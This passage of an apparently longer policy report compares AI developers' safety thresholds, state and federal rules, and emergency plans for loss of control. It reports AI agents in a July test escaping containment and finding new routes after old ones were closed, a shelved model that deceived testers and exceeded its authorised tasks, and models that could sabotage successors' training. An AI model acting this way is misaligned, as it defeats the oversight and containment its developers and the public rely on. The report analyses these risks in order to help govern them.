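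Google DeepMind also applies some safeguards before a model reaches one of its Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added a further category, Tracked Capability Levels, in some fields. Acting before a threshold makes sense because a developer usually has to run a model to find out which threshold it has reached. OpenAI's July test, for example, measured hacking ability. If its result had triggered stronger containment, the agents would already have escaped. *The AGI Containment Problem* raised the same difficulty in 2016.

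### When only the company uses the model

Internal use deserves its own rules because a company's staff may give a model more access than any customer would. Anthropic's threshold for this risk covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic thinks the danger will first arise inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with its successors' training or with the evidence about their safety.

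At this threshold, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. It expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it. It makes a firmer commitment to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of this kind than any it has publicly analysed. That would help outsiders judge the risk but do little to stop an escape, which can happen much faster. The July agents took about three days to get from a new message board to Hugging Face's servers.

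OpenAI's rule applies earlier, at least on paper. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model with High hacking ability probably needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment, though the rule's wording is unclear. Google DeepMind reviews safety cases before large-scale internal deployment of models that reach its critical levels for AI research. A developer could still argue that even a large test is not a deployment.

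California's law covers internal use indirectly. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that includes how they manage the risk of a model getting around oversight while staff are using it. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Each company chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, so the law mainly holds companies to promises they have already made.

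### At release and afterwards

The rules are most detailed for a model's release. California requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it. Under the EU Code, developers assess and mitigate loss of control as one of four systemic risks, alongside chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

An assessment is limited by the evidence behind it, which Uuk and colleagues found to be weak. They warn that published tests may consistently lag behind the newest models. They also expect the evidence for loss of control to look weaker than the evidence for dangers with simpler causes, even where the danger is comparable, so they advise regulators not to require equally strong evidence for both.

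After release, developers have to report what goes wrong. Stix and colleagues note that California counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report. But the statute covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either from the July attack. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the July agents meet those conditions. The normal 15-day reporting deadline is reasonable for learning from an incident but far too long for stopping one.

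### The accord and the bills

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed a set of these called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may work for their first month without a common standard. Auditors could in principle examine every stage of a model's life, but whether they will depends on those standards.

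Members of Congress have proposed three stronger measures, but none has become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is a strong check on release but comes late for containment. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would apply earliest in development. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, where they might see warning signs like the ones OpenAI's staff saw in May. Developers would also be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties,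 which gives them a reason to take precautions at every stage.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. The evaluators would then start work on systems very different from those Congress had in mind.

### A release that OpenAI shelved

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, under its own release standards. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of those standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra,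 in November, and acknowledges that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a planned product for safety reasons, despite commercial pressure. But the model already existed, and OpenAI had to run it to discover the problem. Shelving a release protects customers but doesn't limit what a model can reach inside the company. That protection also depends on tests catching the problem, and a model that deceived its testers more skilfully might have passed.

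### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress is meant to take effect earlier. The company would meet it by having models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also meet it if it were to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at double the previous rate, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research, with further acceleration likely.

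Doubling the rate here means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, which makes training 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective. At double the rate, training would become 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective in a year.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's view changed in its stock market filings. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 9 November it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, basing the decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build rather than on anything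 its existing models had shown.

Acting on expectations makes sense for a safeguard that takes time to build. Benchmarks measure finished models, so by the time they show an acceleration, the research that caused it is already over. But forecasts are hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects, and it redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A company could also use private forecasts to declare that it had not met a threshold.

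The practical consequences are modest so far. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats from people and models. It also plans unusually ambitious security projects, more systematic alignment tests, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It had launched the security projects by April, before the announcement (Anthropic, 2026).

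None of these measures requires Anthropic to stop. It promises to delay development in only two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross this threshold. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic based its November decision on the pace of progress and not on a particular model, so it is unclear whether either promise now applies. The company says it can still pause in other circumstances.

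OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement is much higher. It is reached when an AI agent is superhuman at research, or when AI has, for several months, produced a generation's improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that both conditions would be met too late and are hard to measure. It proposes halting when METR's time horizon, as judged by an independent body, reaches two months, or about 334 working hours. The horizon is now 27 hours and at the present pace would reach that limit in roughly 13 months. The limit is debatable, but outsiders could check whether a company had reached it.

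### Plans for an emergency

Even early safeguards can fail, so people need to write emergency plans in advance. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidental losses of control, such as many systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, from adversarial ones, in which a system works against the people overseeing it. For accidents, people need to install automatic circuit-breakers beforehand, like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes. An adversarial system adapts, so people need a series of increasingly drastic measures and someone with the authority to order them.

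| Severity class | Measures against an adversarial system | Circuit-breakers for an accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it | Automatic off switches, sandboxes, points where a person must approve |
| 1 | Shutting down networks, cutting off computing power, a coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks |
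| 2 | Shutting down power and production, despite catastrophic damage | Shutdowns across several countries |

The July incident was much less serious than the catastrophes Gruetzemacher has in mind, and it had features of both types. The agents coordinated in a way that nobody had planned, as in an accident, but they also found new routes after OpenAI closed old ones, as an adversary would. The incident illustrates his warning that people must remove a threat before they relax containment. OpenAI resumed testing soon after it rebuilt the compromised service, and the agents were quickly online again.

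The most drastic measures could do terrible harm themselves. Cutting off power would disable life-support equipment, and losing computer networks could disrupt supplies of food and medicine. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing backups for these systems first, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown that they know people can survive. The only defense against a system that nobody could bring back under control is to close off its possible routes to power beforehand, for example by putting physical, human-controlled shutdowns on energy infrastructure.

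Stix and colleagues think emergency plans would be necessary even if researchers solved alignment, because an aligned system can still malfunction. These plans also depend on somebody noticing the problem. OpenAI's ability to halt a model in 35 seconds would have helped little in July if its staff had still waited 54 days for an alarm.

### Safeguards for the wrong system

Rules written well in advance may not suit the systems that developers eventually build. Anthropic's policy provides several examples. The original 2023 version required stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive independently. A year later, Anthropic decided that the levels of ability it had chosen did not justify the stricter safeguards. It also found that testing models every three months left too little time for thorough tests. In 2026 it stopped listing the controls that future models would need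 because it found such lists "overly rigid", and in July it again revised its threshold for automated AI research. OpenAI also published its first framework well before any model had the abilities that the company now has to manage.

So the objection is right about detailed lists of safeguards, but it doesn't justify every change companies have made. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. When it replaced that commitment with conditional ones in February 2026, its main argument was that if one developer paused while its competitors went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may be true, but it supports binding every developer and is unrelated to whether anyone can predict the right safeguards.

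Some precautions also suit almost any system. Stix and colleagues recommend controlling where people use a system, what tools it has and what it is allowed to do with them, because these are easier to judge than its abilities and motives. A developer that gives an agent only the access it needs for a task doesn't have to predict how the agent might misuse any further access.

Lawmakers could also require developers to make a convincing case for safety before large-scale testing or internal use, but let them use whatever evidence suits the model. Anthropic's recommendations and OpenAI's safety cases already take this form. Someone would then have to judge whether the case was convincing. Anthropic thinks this should ideally be done by third parties that oversee all the leading developers, but for now its own chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision.
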